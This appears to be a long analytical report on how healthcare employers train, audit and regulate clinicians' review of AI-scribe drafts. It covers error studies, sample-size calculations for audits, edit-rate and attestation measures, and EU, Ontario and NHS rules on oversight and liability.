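Health services already teach safety with a "room of errors", a simulated hospital room where students search for staged hazards. In *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge*, eight teams of nursing students found 77.2% of the errors. They found 79.2% of the medication errors but only 56.3% of the patient identification errors, and only one team noticed the soiled bedsheets. A teacher can use such results to show students what they tend to overlook. But the exercise involved no AI, and the results do not show whether students find more errors afterwards.

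Several medical researchers recommend training staff with examples that show an AI tool's weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests simulations with intentionally wrong AI recommendations. Gaube and colleagues propose a library of selected cases that show a tool's strengths as well as its weaknesses, though they call the best design an open research question. Neither paper tested its proposal.

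*Learning to Trust* provides some indirect support for the mechanism, because participants became better at judging an AI's confidence scores once they could find out whether its answers were right. Practice on clinical drafts would have to be harder than that task to be useful. A misspelt drug name is easy to plant and find, but staff also need practice with missing facts and persuasive mistakes. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians usually gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one, so an exercise could include citations that cover the right disease but don't support the AI's answer.

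The exercise should also include drafts with no errors, so that staff cannot score well by objecting to everything. Trainers could measure the benefit by testing staff on different drafts before and after the exercise, counting the errors they catch and the correct statements they change. Staff in an exercise know errors are present, though, so they may search harder than they would in a clinic where only one draft in 50 is wrong. Planting occasional errors in ordinary work would be a more realistic test.

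The order of the examples may matter too. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow it later, so they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten images in their own experiment. The mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion* also began with correct suggestions. Many product demonstrations probably do the same, since a supplier has little reason to begin with failures.

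Showing mistakes early can make staff too wary of a tool. Vicente and Matute also cite research in which a bad first impression made people too reluctant to use an algorithm. A trainer who opened with five alarming failures of a tool that is right 98% of the time would give staff a false picture of it. Showing those failures together with how often they occur would be more accurate.

### Committing to an answer first

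Writing one's own answer first takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds for those who saw the analysis first. The difference was not statistically significant. But six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group had not followed the instructions, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Without those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was significant. A doctor who spent an extra 92 seconds on each of 20 patients a day would need about another half an hour.

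Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice scored no better than those who saw the advice first. But the trial contained little bad advice, and answering first should help most when the advice is bad. It may be worthwhile when an error would be serious and the doctor is often right unaided, but wasteful when the AI is much more accurate.

Writing a full note before seeing the AI scribe's version would defeat the purpose of the tool in routine use. Talwalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, tried this approach with 47 first-year medical students at Yale. Each student examined an actor playing a patient, wrote a note, then revised it using an AI-generated note of the same encounter. The quality of the notes hardly changed, and the researchers suggest that writing first may have protected the students' reasoning. The study didn't test this explanation, because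 no group started from the AI note.

The protection seems to have been incomplete, because scores fell slightly for the "chief complaint", the line that states why the patient came. Only 8 of the 47 AI notes included the duration of the symptoms in that line, and the researchers think students copied the shorter wording. If so, some students deleted a useful fact from their own note because the AI had left it out. More than half of the students had said that the AI note omitted important details.

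A GP could try a quicker version by writing down, before opening the draft, the three or four facts that the note must include. This would take seconds and help catch omissions, which are otherwise hard to notice. Researchers could easily test it by removing one of those facts from some of the drafts.

Some habits for examining a draft work better than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that made people think about an AI's plan before accepting its draft. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. People judged the AI's work most accurately when prompted to consider the plan's assumptions. Those given "what if" prompts were the least accurate, worse than those given no prompts. Adding "what if" prompts to the ones about assumptions did not help, so adding questions to a checklist does not necessarily improve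 it.

Chen, Leung and Bajra, in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, would apply the same principle to trainees over a longer period. Trainees would start using AI scribes only after showing they can write good notes, and teachers would then assess how well the trainees spot omissions and invented statements. This is sensible given the risk that trainees who rely on AI never learn the skill themselves, but the editorial presents no data on whether it works.

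### Who attends, and how long does it last?

*Implementation of AI in oncology*, a review of studies from several countries, found that most of the clinical AI projects it covered gave users little or no formal instruction. One project showed trainee surgeons a one-minute video. Some of the British social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute also felt they had received too little training.

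Staff may not take a course just because it is offered. Ontario's government launched a voluntary course, Responsible Use of AI, for its public service in January 2024. By August 2025, only 1,800 of 55,000 staff (3%) had completed it, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 staff visited AI-related websites. Even if all 1,800 were among them, about 10,200 of the visitors (85%) had not completed the course.

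The few who volunteer may also be the staff who need the course least, because they already take an interest in AI. The Auditor General recommended measures to ensure that all staff take the training, with refreshers as the government's use of AI grows. This would solve the attendance problem, but much of the course covers which websites are safe and what data staff may upload. An employee could follow all of that advice and still approve an inaccurate summary. Similarly, an employer with a legal duty to promote AI literacy can count the staff who completed a course much more easily than the errors they catch afterwards.

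No one knows how often staff need a refresher. The Estonian students and the Dutch radiologists used the AI straight after their lesson, and the French pupils used it two days later. None of these studies tested people months later, when a long run of good output might have made them less careful. An employer could test staff with a few seeded errors after one, three and six months, and repeat the training when their scores drop.

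A software update can also make a course out of date. Staff trained on the software in the NYU Langone study might still look mainly for events in the wrong order and pay less attention to the errors that newer models make. The general lesson that fluent text can be wrong would still apply, as would the habit of forming one's own answer first. But after each major update, employers would need to revise the instruction on the tool's specific failures and the practice drafts based on them. They can do this only if the supplier tells them that the model has changed.

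## What can an audit detect, and which audits have been tried?

An audit can measure how often an AI tool makes mistakes or how often staff let those mistakes through. Most published audits measured only the tool, so they give an employer some idea of how many errors reviewers need to catch, but not how many they do catch.

### Auditing the tool and auditing the people

An auditor checks an AI scribe by comparing its drafts with recordings of the consultations. Auditing the people who use it also requires the notes they signed, because an error in both the draft and the signed note is one the reviewer missed. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and 30 of those errors remain after sign-off, the tool's error rate is 5%, the reviewers' miss rate is 60%, and 3% of signed notes contain a serious error. An employer who knows only the 3% figure cannot tell whether to replace the software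 or improve the checking.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that every pilot reports accuracy but almost none reports whether anyone can detect the errors. It recommends two easy tests: running the same input three times and checking that cited passages exist. Both still test the tool, although they give some idea of how hard its mistakes would be to catch.

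An auditor also has to know which records AI helped to write. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, staff can draft clinical notes with two general-purpose chatbots, but the department cannot identify those notes afterwards. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found no mention of AI in a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. This is weak evidence that AI caused no harm, because the system had no category for AI and a safety manager might record only what happened to the patient. The department now plans to add a category. An "AI-generated" label could therefore be useful to auditors even if it does little for reviewers.

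### Ontario's test of AI scribes

In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario reported on how the province had chosen AI scribes for its health professionals. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had given all bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed the systems' notes and found inaccuracies in those from all 20 systems that later won approval.

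| Problem in the notes | Approved systems (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed mental health details in both tests | 6 |

Some of the invented statements could have affected care. One was that the doctor had found no masses, although the recordings contained no discussion of masses.

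The figures are shares of systems, not of notes. Each system wrote only two notes, so a 45% share of systems with invented content would correspond to about one note in four if every note carried the same risk. Two scripted consultations are also too few to represent a doctor's ordinary work. But the test may have made the products look better than they are, because vendors generated the notes offline. They signed a declaration that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

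Accuracy hardly affected which systems won approval. It counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4% of the score, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The approved systems averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. There was no minimum, so a system could score zero for accuracy and still reach the 371 points it needed overall. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight. It agreed to introduce minimum scores in future, but in its response it mentioned them only for security and privacy.

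The province told doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended that vendors add a compulsory attestation, in which the user records that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to exploring with vendors whether this would be feasible in future purchases.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objects that the province tested products from 2024, which better ones have since replaced, and that the auditor did not examine how doctors use the tools now. Falk is right that the results are a poor guide to current error rates, because any audit goes out of date when the vendor changes the software. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), the auditor's office checks progress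 on its recommendations after two and five years, which is slow for a product that may change several times a year.

Falk also says that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes. But Ontario's test did not cover how well they do this, and it still needs to be tested with newer scribes. The national programme that followed provides little evidence on this either. Vendors had to demonstrate their products live, but the evaluation results presented to the C.D. Howe Institute's working group were mostly clinicians' opinions and reported time savings. About 90% of clinicians considered the tool valuable, but they could have thought so whether or not they checked its notes carefully.

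### Comparing AI notes with human notes

Reddy and colleagues, working with the Veterans Health Administration, compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers. HealthDay (2026) reports that both worked from audio recordings of five standardised primary care cases. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a human or an AI had written each note, scored it in ten areas for a maximum of 50 points. Human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest in the case of acute low back pain, with human notes averaging 43.8 points and AI notes 20.3. Across all cases, the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale.

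Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician notes that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. These conditions are common enough in clinics to be worth testing, but an average over five cases depends heavily on how many are difficult.

The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) compared AI drafts with notes written by physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. These clinicians worked from a recording without also having to examine a patient, so their notes may have been better than those a doctor would write during a busy clinic. More importantly for over-reliance, the raters scored AI drafts that no clinician had corrected. The comparison is a strong argument against filing unreviewed drafts, but it does not show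 whether doctors with a scribe produce worse records than doctors without one. Testing that would require scoring the drafts after clinicians had reviewed them.

Other comparisons have been more favourable to AI. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' own notes on the same appointments. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough but slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83), so notes can score higher overall even when they are less accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adult patients but worse for children.

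General ratings can also hide omissions. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, evaluators rated the notes of three of six products "excellent", although all six had left something out or deleted words. An auditor who wants to know what reviewers have to catch should count specific errors and rate how serious each is.

### A hospital pilot in which doctors rated their own notes

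In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) counted specific errors in AI-drafted notes. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts (4.7%). For each rated draft, they recorded whether it had any of four types of error and how much harm the error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5.

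| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (content nobody had discussed) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (real content wrongly included or attributed) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that could disadvantage vulnerable patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error with a severity of 4 or 5. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious.

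The main weakness is that the physicians audited notes from their own consultations. They had been in the room, so they could recognise invented statements that an outsider would need a recording to identify. But a physician who forgot that the patient had mentioned weight loss could miss the omission both when signing the note and when rating the draft. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare drafts with transcripts.

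The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They may have skipped busy days, when they would also have had less time to check drafts. They rated the drafts rather than the notes they signed, so the pilot cannot show how many of the 19 serious errors reached a patient's record.

Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, so a hospital could repeat the exercise after each software update. An independent auditor could make it more informative by also checking a few of the same drafts against recordings to estimate how many errors the physicians had missed.

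### How many notes must an auditor read?

A small audit can easily miss a rare error. If an error occurs in 1% of notes, the chance that a randomly chosen note does not contain it is 0.99, and the chance that none of *n* notes contains it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the auditor needs the smallest *n* for which

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = 299.

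This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor missed 65% of errors, as physicians did in the MedStar simulation, they would recognise an error in only 0.35% of notes. The calculation would become 0.9965ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and the auditor would need to check 855 notes.

| How often the error occurs | Notes needed if the auditor catches every error | Notes needed if the auditor misses 65% |
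|---|---|---|
| 5% of notes | 59 | 170 |
| 1% of notes | 299 | 855 |
| 0.1% of notes | 2,995 | 8,558 |

The right-hand column is pessimistic, because an auditor with a recording and no patients waiting should miss fewer than 65%. The middle column is too optimistic, especially for omissions. At ten minutes a note, auditing 299 notes would take about 50 hours, and auditing 855 would take more than 140.

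With 356 ratings, the Davis physicians had a 97% chance of finding an error present in 1% of drafts if they recognised every instance, but only a 71% chance if they missed 65% of instances. A British social work team that checked 20 AI-assisted cases had at most an 18% chance, so finding no such errors in 20 cases is very weak evidence that they are absent.

If a sample of 299 notes contains no instances of a particular error, that error probably affects fewer than 1% of notes, though it may still occur. This estimate assumes that the sample is random and that errors occur independently. If a scribe makes most of its mistakes with one accent or in one noisy clinic, an auditor who samples only a few clinics could miss the problem. It would make sense to select some notes at random and add others from situations where errors are likely or especially dangerous, such as a change of medicine.

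Auditing the reviewers takes even more notes, because only faulty drafts can show how many errors they miss. If 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error, an auditor would have to compare about 940 drafts with their recordings to find 50 with a serious error for the reviewer to catch. Employers understandably look for easier measures that their software already collects.

### Edit rates

The easiest measure to obtain is how much of each draft staff change. In the Davis pilot, the vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. As with the hospital summaries at NYU Langone, nobody can tell from these figures alone whether the drafts were good or the reviews were careless.

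Clinicians often edit drafts that contain no error. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 encounters recorded with a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained added information the AI had no access to, such as a test result nobody mentioned aloud. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that billing rules, legal scrutiny and the conventions of a specialty also lead clinicians to rewrite drafts.

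The content of an edit does not show whether it corrected an error. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits to 200 notes. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40% of the edits, and medicines in 27%. Many edits looked like corrections, but the researchers did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the final notes right.

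Personal habits make it hard to compare clinicians by edit rate. On average, individual Davis physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of words. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also identified a small group of heavy editors, who probably restructured whole drafts. The three ear, nose and throat specialists in the Davis pilot reported no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the notes with editing data. Family doctors changed 8.3%, although their lowest-rated draft scored only 1.8 out of 4. A manager who ranked departments by edit rate could easily have concluded that the software worked worse for the specialists than for the family doctors.

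Edit rates are more useful for following the same clinician over time. Taylor and colleagues propose monitoring untouched and heavily edited notes for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. If a doctor who used to leave 10% of drafts untouched now leaves 60%, the software may have improved or the doctor may have stopped reading. A manager would have to compare some of the doctor's notes with recordings to find out which.

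### Time to sign-off and agreement rates

Software can also record how long a draft was open before the clinician signed it. A very short time can show that the note wasn't read properly, because nobody can read 500 words properly in five seconds. A longer time is only weak evidence of checking, because the clinician may have answered the phone with the note still on the screen. In simulations described by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, but an employer who made that a minimum would mostly teach staff to leave drafts open for longer.

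The delay between the consultation and sign-off may be a better measure. Notes that a GP approves hours after the consultation are worth sampling, because the GP's memory will have faded, although late approval does not prove that anything is wrong.

For tools that suggest a decision, the equivalent measure is the agreement rate, which becomes less informative as the tool becomes more accurate. If a tool is right in 98 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees 98 times and a reviewer who accepts everything agrees 100 times. A third reviewer could also agree 98 times by accepting both wrong suggestions and rejecting two right ones. An auditor can tell the three reviewers apart only by finding out which suggestions were wrong.

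### Attestation

An attestation shows who took responsibility for a note and when. That is useful if a patient complains, and the prompt to attest may remind some clinicians to look again. But if the software will not file a note until someone ticks the box, the attestation rate will be 100% whether or not anyone reads the notes, so a hospital cannot use that rate as evidence of human review.

No published trial seems to have tested whether attestation makes clinicians catch more errors in AI drafts. Early research on pilots gives some reason to doubt that it does, because making them more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The Ontario auditor's recommendation might therefore not improve the notes, although it would create a clearer record of responsibility.

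A more specific declaration might work better. A doctor could confirm the medicine, dose and allergies separately, or retype the dose without seeing the draft. Retyping the dose would give an auditor an entry to compare with the AI's text, but it would take more time, so it would suit only a few high-risk facts.

### Seeded errors

Seeding drafts with errors is the most direct way to test reviewers, because the auditor knows where the mistakes are. An employer can create 50 faulty drafts instead of searching 940 notes for them. As in a training exercise, the auditor should also count the correct statements that reviewers change.

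The results of an audit that plants errors apply only to the kinds of error planted. Staff could catch every altered dose and still miss an unfamiliar kind of mistake. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) therefore defines its measure of checking ability with respect to a specified error. A hospital could base its planted errors on ones that patients and colleagues have reported, and update them when the software changes.

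Gan and Gan are mainly concerned with how staff would perform if an automated checker failed. If a hospital uses a second program to flag doubtful statements in AI drafts, staff may catch nearly every seeded error because the program points them out, so the auditor also has to test staff with the program off. The nuclear industry already tests people directly, and licensed reactor operators in the US must pass an operating test every year.

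Small samples also limit audits that use seeded errors, which are much better for assessing a department than for ranking its staff. If a doctor misses 6 of 10 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 26% to 88%, far too wide a range for judging that doctor's competence. If 20 doctors each review 10 errors and miss 60% of them overall, the margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more if the doctors' miss rates differ widely.

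The seeded-error tests of clinicians described so far took place in simulations. In live work, an employer would have to make sure a planted error could never reach a patient, for example by having the software restore the correct text at sign-off and tell the doctor about the planted error. Even then, a doctor might act on a false dose before signing. Separate practice drafts would be safer but less realistic.

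### Does feedback from an audit improve performance?

Finding missed errors helps patients only if somebody acts on the results. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 randomised trials with evidence up to June 2020, examined the effect of showing health professionals how their practice compares with a standard. In the studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points. When the reviewers gave larger studies more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

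All of this evidence predates the AI scribes and language models now in use, and there seems to be no published trial of giving clinicians feedback on how well they check AI output. Most of the trials dealt with prescribing or ordering tests, where a doctor can follow a clear rule, such as avoiding antibiotics for a cold. Noticing an unexpected omission in a fluent note is a different task, and a doctor who learns about one missed allergy may be no better at spotting the next missing fact.

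The effect could also be larger, because feedback tended to help more when performance was poor to begin with, and physicians who miss two-thirds of planted errors have plenty of room to improve. Larger effects were also associated with reporting on individuals rather than teams, comparing them with the best-performing colleagues, having a respected local colleague deliver the results, and setting a specific plan for improvement. Each doctor would see too few planted errors for a reliable individual score, but a hospital could still show doctors the particular errors they missed.

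A trial of audit feedback would be fairly easy to design. All clinics would review drafts with the same seeded errors, and a random half would receive feedback on what they had missed. Three months later, researchers would count how many new errors each group caught and how many correct statements it changed. The feedback should probably not be too frequent. The Cochrane reviewers unexpectedly found that repeated feedback was associated with a smaller effect, although this came from comparisons between trials, not a direct test.

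## What do laws and professional regulators require, and how are they enforced?

Most rules on AI in licensed work require a person to review the output. Few define an adequate review, and almost none require testing whether reviewers catch errors. Enforcement is most visible in the courts, where judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing nonexistent cases that AI generated. The UK regulators of doctors and nurses had received only 19 complaints about clinicians' use of AI by early July 2026.

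### Labels that disappear after review

California has a labelling law specifically for clinical messages. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The law exempts messages about appointments or bills, and any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

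Physicians who break California's law on AI-generated patient communications come under the jurisdiction of the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart (Medical Board of California, 2024). ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* adds that facilities risk fines and action against their licences. Duane Morris' *California passes novel law governing generative AI healthcare* notes that the statute lists no specific penalties and relies on existing disciplinary procedures for each type of provider.

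The exemption removes the label on the presumption that human review works. The physicians in the MedStar simulation missed most of the planted errors, yet they could have sent those messages to real patients in California without a disclaimer, because a licensed provider had read each one. The statute does not define "read and reviewed", so it is unclear whether a quick glance would suffice. A law firm warns on LexBlog that review could become a rubber stamp and that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

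The exemption gives clinics that dislike the disclaimer a reason to have a clinician read every message. Messages that no clinician has read are probably the most dangerous, and they still need the disclaimer. But the exemption also makes the law hard to enforce. A message without a disclaimer may have been written by a doctor, drafted by AI and reviewed by a doctor, or drafted by AI and illegally sent without review. The patient can't tell which, so has no reason to complain, and the medical board would need the clinic's own logs to find out.

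Article 50 of the EU AI Act has a similar exemption. Since August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A hospital could publish an AI-drafted web page about a measles outbreak without a label if an employee had reviewed it and the hospital held editorial responsibility. The duty does not apply to an ordinary discharge letter or case note, because neither is published to inform the public.

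NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* calls it good practice to end a letter with a line stating that an AI scribe helped to write it and that the responsible health or care professional has reviewed it. The reader then knows both facts and can decide whether to query something. The line is only recommended, though, and the reader still has to trust that the review was careful.

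For scribes that do not connect to the clinical record system, the same guidance suggests adding a code to the entry, such as "Audio Dictation". This is a poor label because a consultant could easily assume that the GP dictated the note, when software summarised a conversation. A doctor chooses the content of a dictated note, so it deserves a different level of trust from a software summary.

### Training and oversight under the EU AI Act

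The AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them at work. A hospital or council that gives its staff an AI tool is normally a deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices and tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall outside this category.

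The table follows the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the changes in force since 27 July 2026.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | All |
| 13 | Providers | State the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that affect it | High-risk |
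| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | High-risk |
| 26 | Deployers | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | High-risk |

Article 4 already applies. The original version, in force from February 2025, required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" to their best extent. Under the amended version, they need only support its development, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller businesses in particular. An online guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, claims that "nothing already in force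 was rolled back", which is hard to reconcile with the change to Article 4.

The weaker duty may have little effect on how many errors staff catch, because there is little evidence that general literacy courses help them catch more. Neither version of the duty required employers to test whether staff catch more errors after training.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. This is a modest goal, since Vicente and Matute's experiment with students showed that awareness of a tool's faults does not reliably change behaviour. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but the article also requires that people be able to detect anomalies and disregard the output in a particular case.

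Article 13 could be more useful for training, because if a provider has to describe the circumstances in which its system becomes less accurate, a hospital can build practice cases around them. Staff can also use Article 26 to argue for more time, since it requires deployers to give the people who oversee a system "the necessary support". The article sets no limit on how many outputs a person can be asked to check, but an employer that expects a radiologist to check 100 AI readings an hour would struggle to show that it had provided this support.

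Some duties in Article 26 would also help auditors. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, such as the system leading to a death or serious harm to someone's health, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. But the logs only record events in the software, so they don't show which outputs were wrong.

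The Act requires a second human check only when a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate. The Act has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis suggested by an AI system, where one person's review can be enough.

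None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, which matters because many hospitals are public. The Act governs organisations, while national law determines who compensates a patient harmed by an error.

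### NHS England's guidance on AI scribes

NHS England's information governance guidance, covered in Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2 April 2026), deals more directly with everyday notes. It makes the user of an ambient scribe responsible and accountable for what goes into the record. The user must check every output soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any mistakes before filing it. A translated consultation may also need checking by someone who understands the language.

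A companion document, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, is for the managers who buy and introduce the tools. It asks them to:

- train staff, and plan for retraining when an update or new function requires it;
- carry out ongoing audits of clinical documentation;
- collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer;
- treat over-reliance and automation bias as risks that need mitigation.

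Neither document is a law, but both rest partly on legal duties. Data protection law requires personal information to be accurate, and the organisation is normally responsible for how a scribe processes it. A false diagnosis in a patient's record could therefore create a data protection problem for the hospital as well as a professional one for the doctor. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, may also look for evidence that a provider has trained its staff and has a process for reporting incidents.

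The guidance on audit gives no sample size and does not call for auditors to compare the AI draft with the signed note. A hospital could audit only finished notes, for completeness and style, and still claim to have followed the guidance.

The information governance guidance on recordings could make a proper audit impossible. Once a professional has signed off a summary, it allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript unless they are needed to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its sample script for patients promises deletion as soon as the professional has checked the notes. Deletion protects privacy, but it also destroys the best evidence of whether the check caught errors. A patient who later disputes the note has no recording or transcript to show what they said.

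Under the exception for monitoring, a hospital could keep the recordings of a few hundred randomly chosen consultations for a short period, audit the notes against them and then delete them. It would have to decide this and change the script before introducing the scribe, because a doctor who has promised to delete a recording should not keep it for an auditor.

Managers cannot assume that NHS England has checked a product's accuracy. Suppliers certify themselves for its national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that they have completed the requirements. The registry does give buyers documents to examine, including evidence of benefit in the NHS.

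### Who answers for an error the reviewer missed?

An injured patient seeking compensation can hold the hospital responsible, while a professional regulator can hold the doctor responsible because its job is to decide whether individuals are safe to practise.

In negligence cases, English courts usually judge clinicians by the Bolam test, which is whether a responsible body of professionals would have accepted what the clinician did. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes from it that the Bolam test still applies and that NHS trusts using AI have a "non-delegable" duty of care, meaning they cannot escape liability by handing the work to someone else.

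It is uncertain how courts will apply the Bolam test to the checking of AI notes. If most GPs come to skim the notes because they are usually right, a GP who missed an error could argue that skimming is accepted practice. A court can reject a common practice that has no logical basis, and evidence that doctors miss serious errors in AI drafts would help a patient's lawyer argue that skimming has none. NHS England describes the law as largely uncharted, with few decided cases.

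NHS clinicians rarely pay compensation personally. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says that clinicians who use AI owe their patients a duty of care, and that its indemnity schemes cover negligence claims on their usual terms. NHS England notes that liability can also fall on a trust or primary care provider if nobody can identify another responsible party, or if the supplier lacks adequate cover. The trust may then sue the supplier, so the contract between them matters.

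Clinicians take a greater legal risk if they choose their own AI tools. According to SSLMCs, which represents GP practices, a June 2025 NHS England notice placed liability for a non-compliant AI scribe on the organisation that deployed it or the individual clinician. A GP who pastes a consultation into an unapproved chatbot is therefore at greater risk than a colleague who uses the practice's scribe, even if both notes contain the same mistake.

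In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, argued that the current position is unfair and that doctors should not automatically be liable for AI errors. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the health department agreed to review the society's recommendations. The objection is strongest where no reasonable check would have exposed the error, and weaker where the doctor had the evidence and did not look at it. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds to review each note, the case is somewhere in between, and it would be wrong to blame the doctor alone.

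The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), whose remit included accountability, delivered its recommendations to the UK government on 10 September 2026. The government promised a separate response.

### What professional regulators expect

The health regulators have mostly applied their existing standards to AI. *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The GMC expects developers, employers and others who create, test or update a tool to remain responsible for that work. Doctors must also work within their competence and report incidents in which software puts patients at risk.

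The page is advice, but it interprets standards that the GMC can enforce by restricting a doctor's practice or removing them from the register. The page does not define an adequate check. Doctors have to judge for themselves whether to open every source link in an AI summary, and would find out whether their judgement was good enough only if someone complained.

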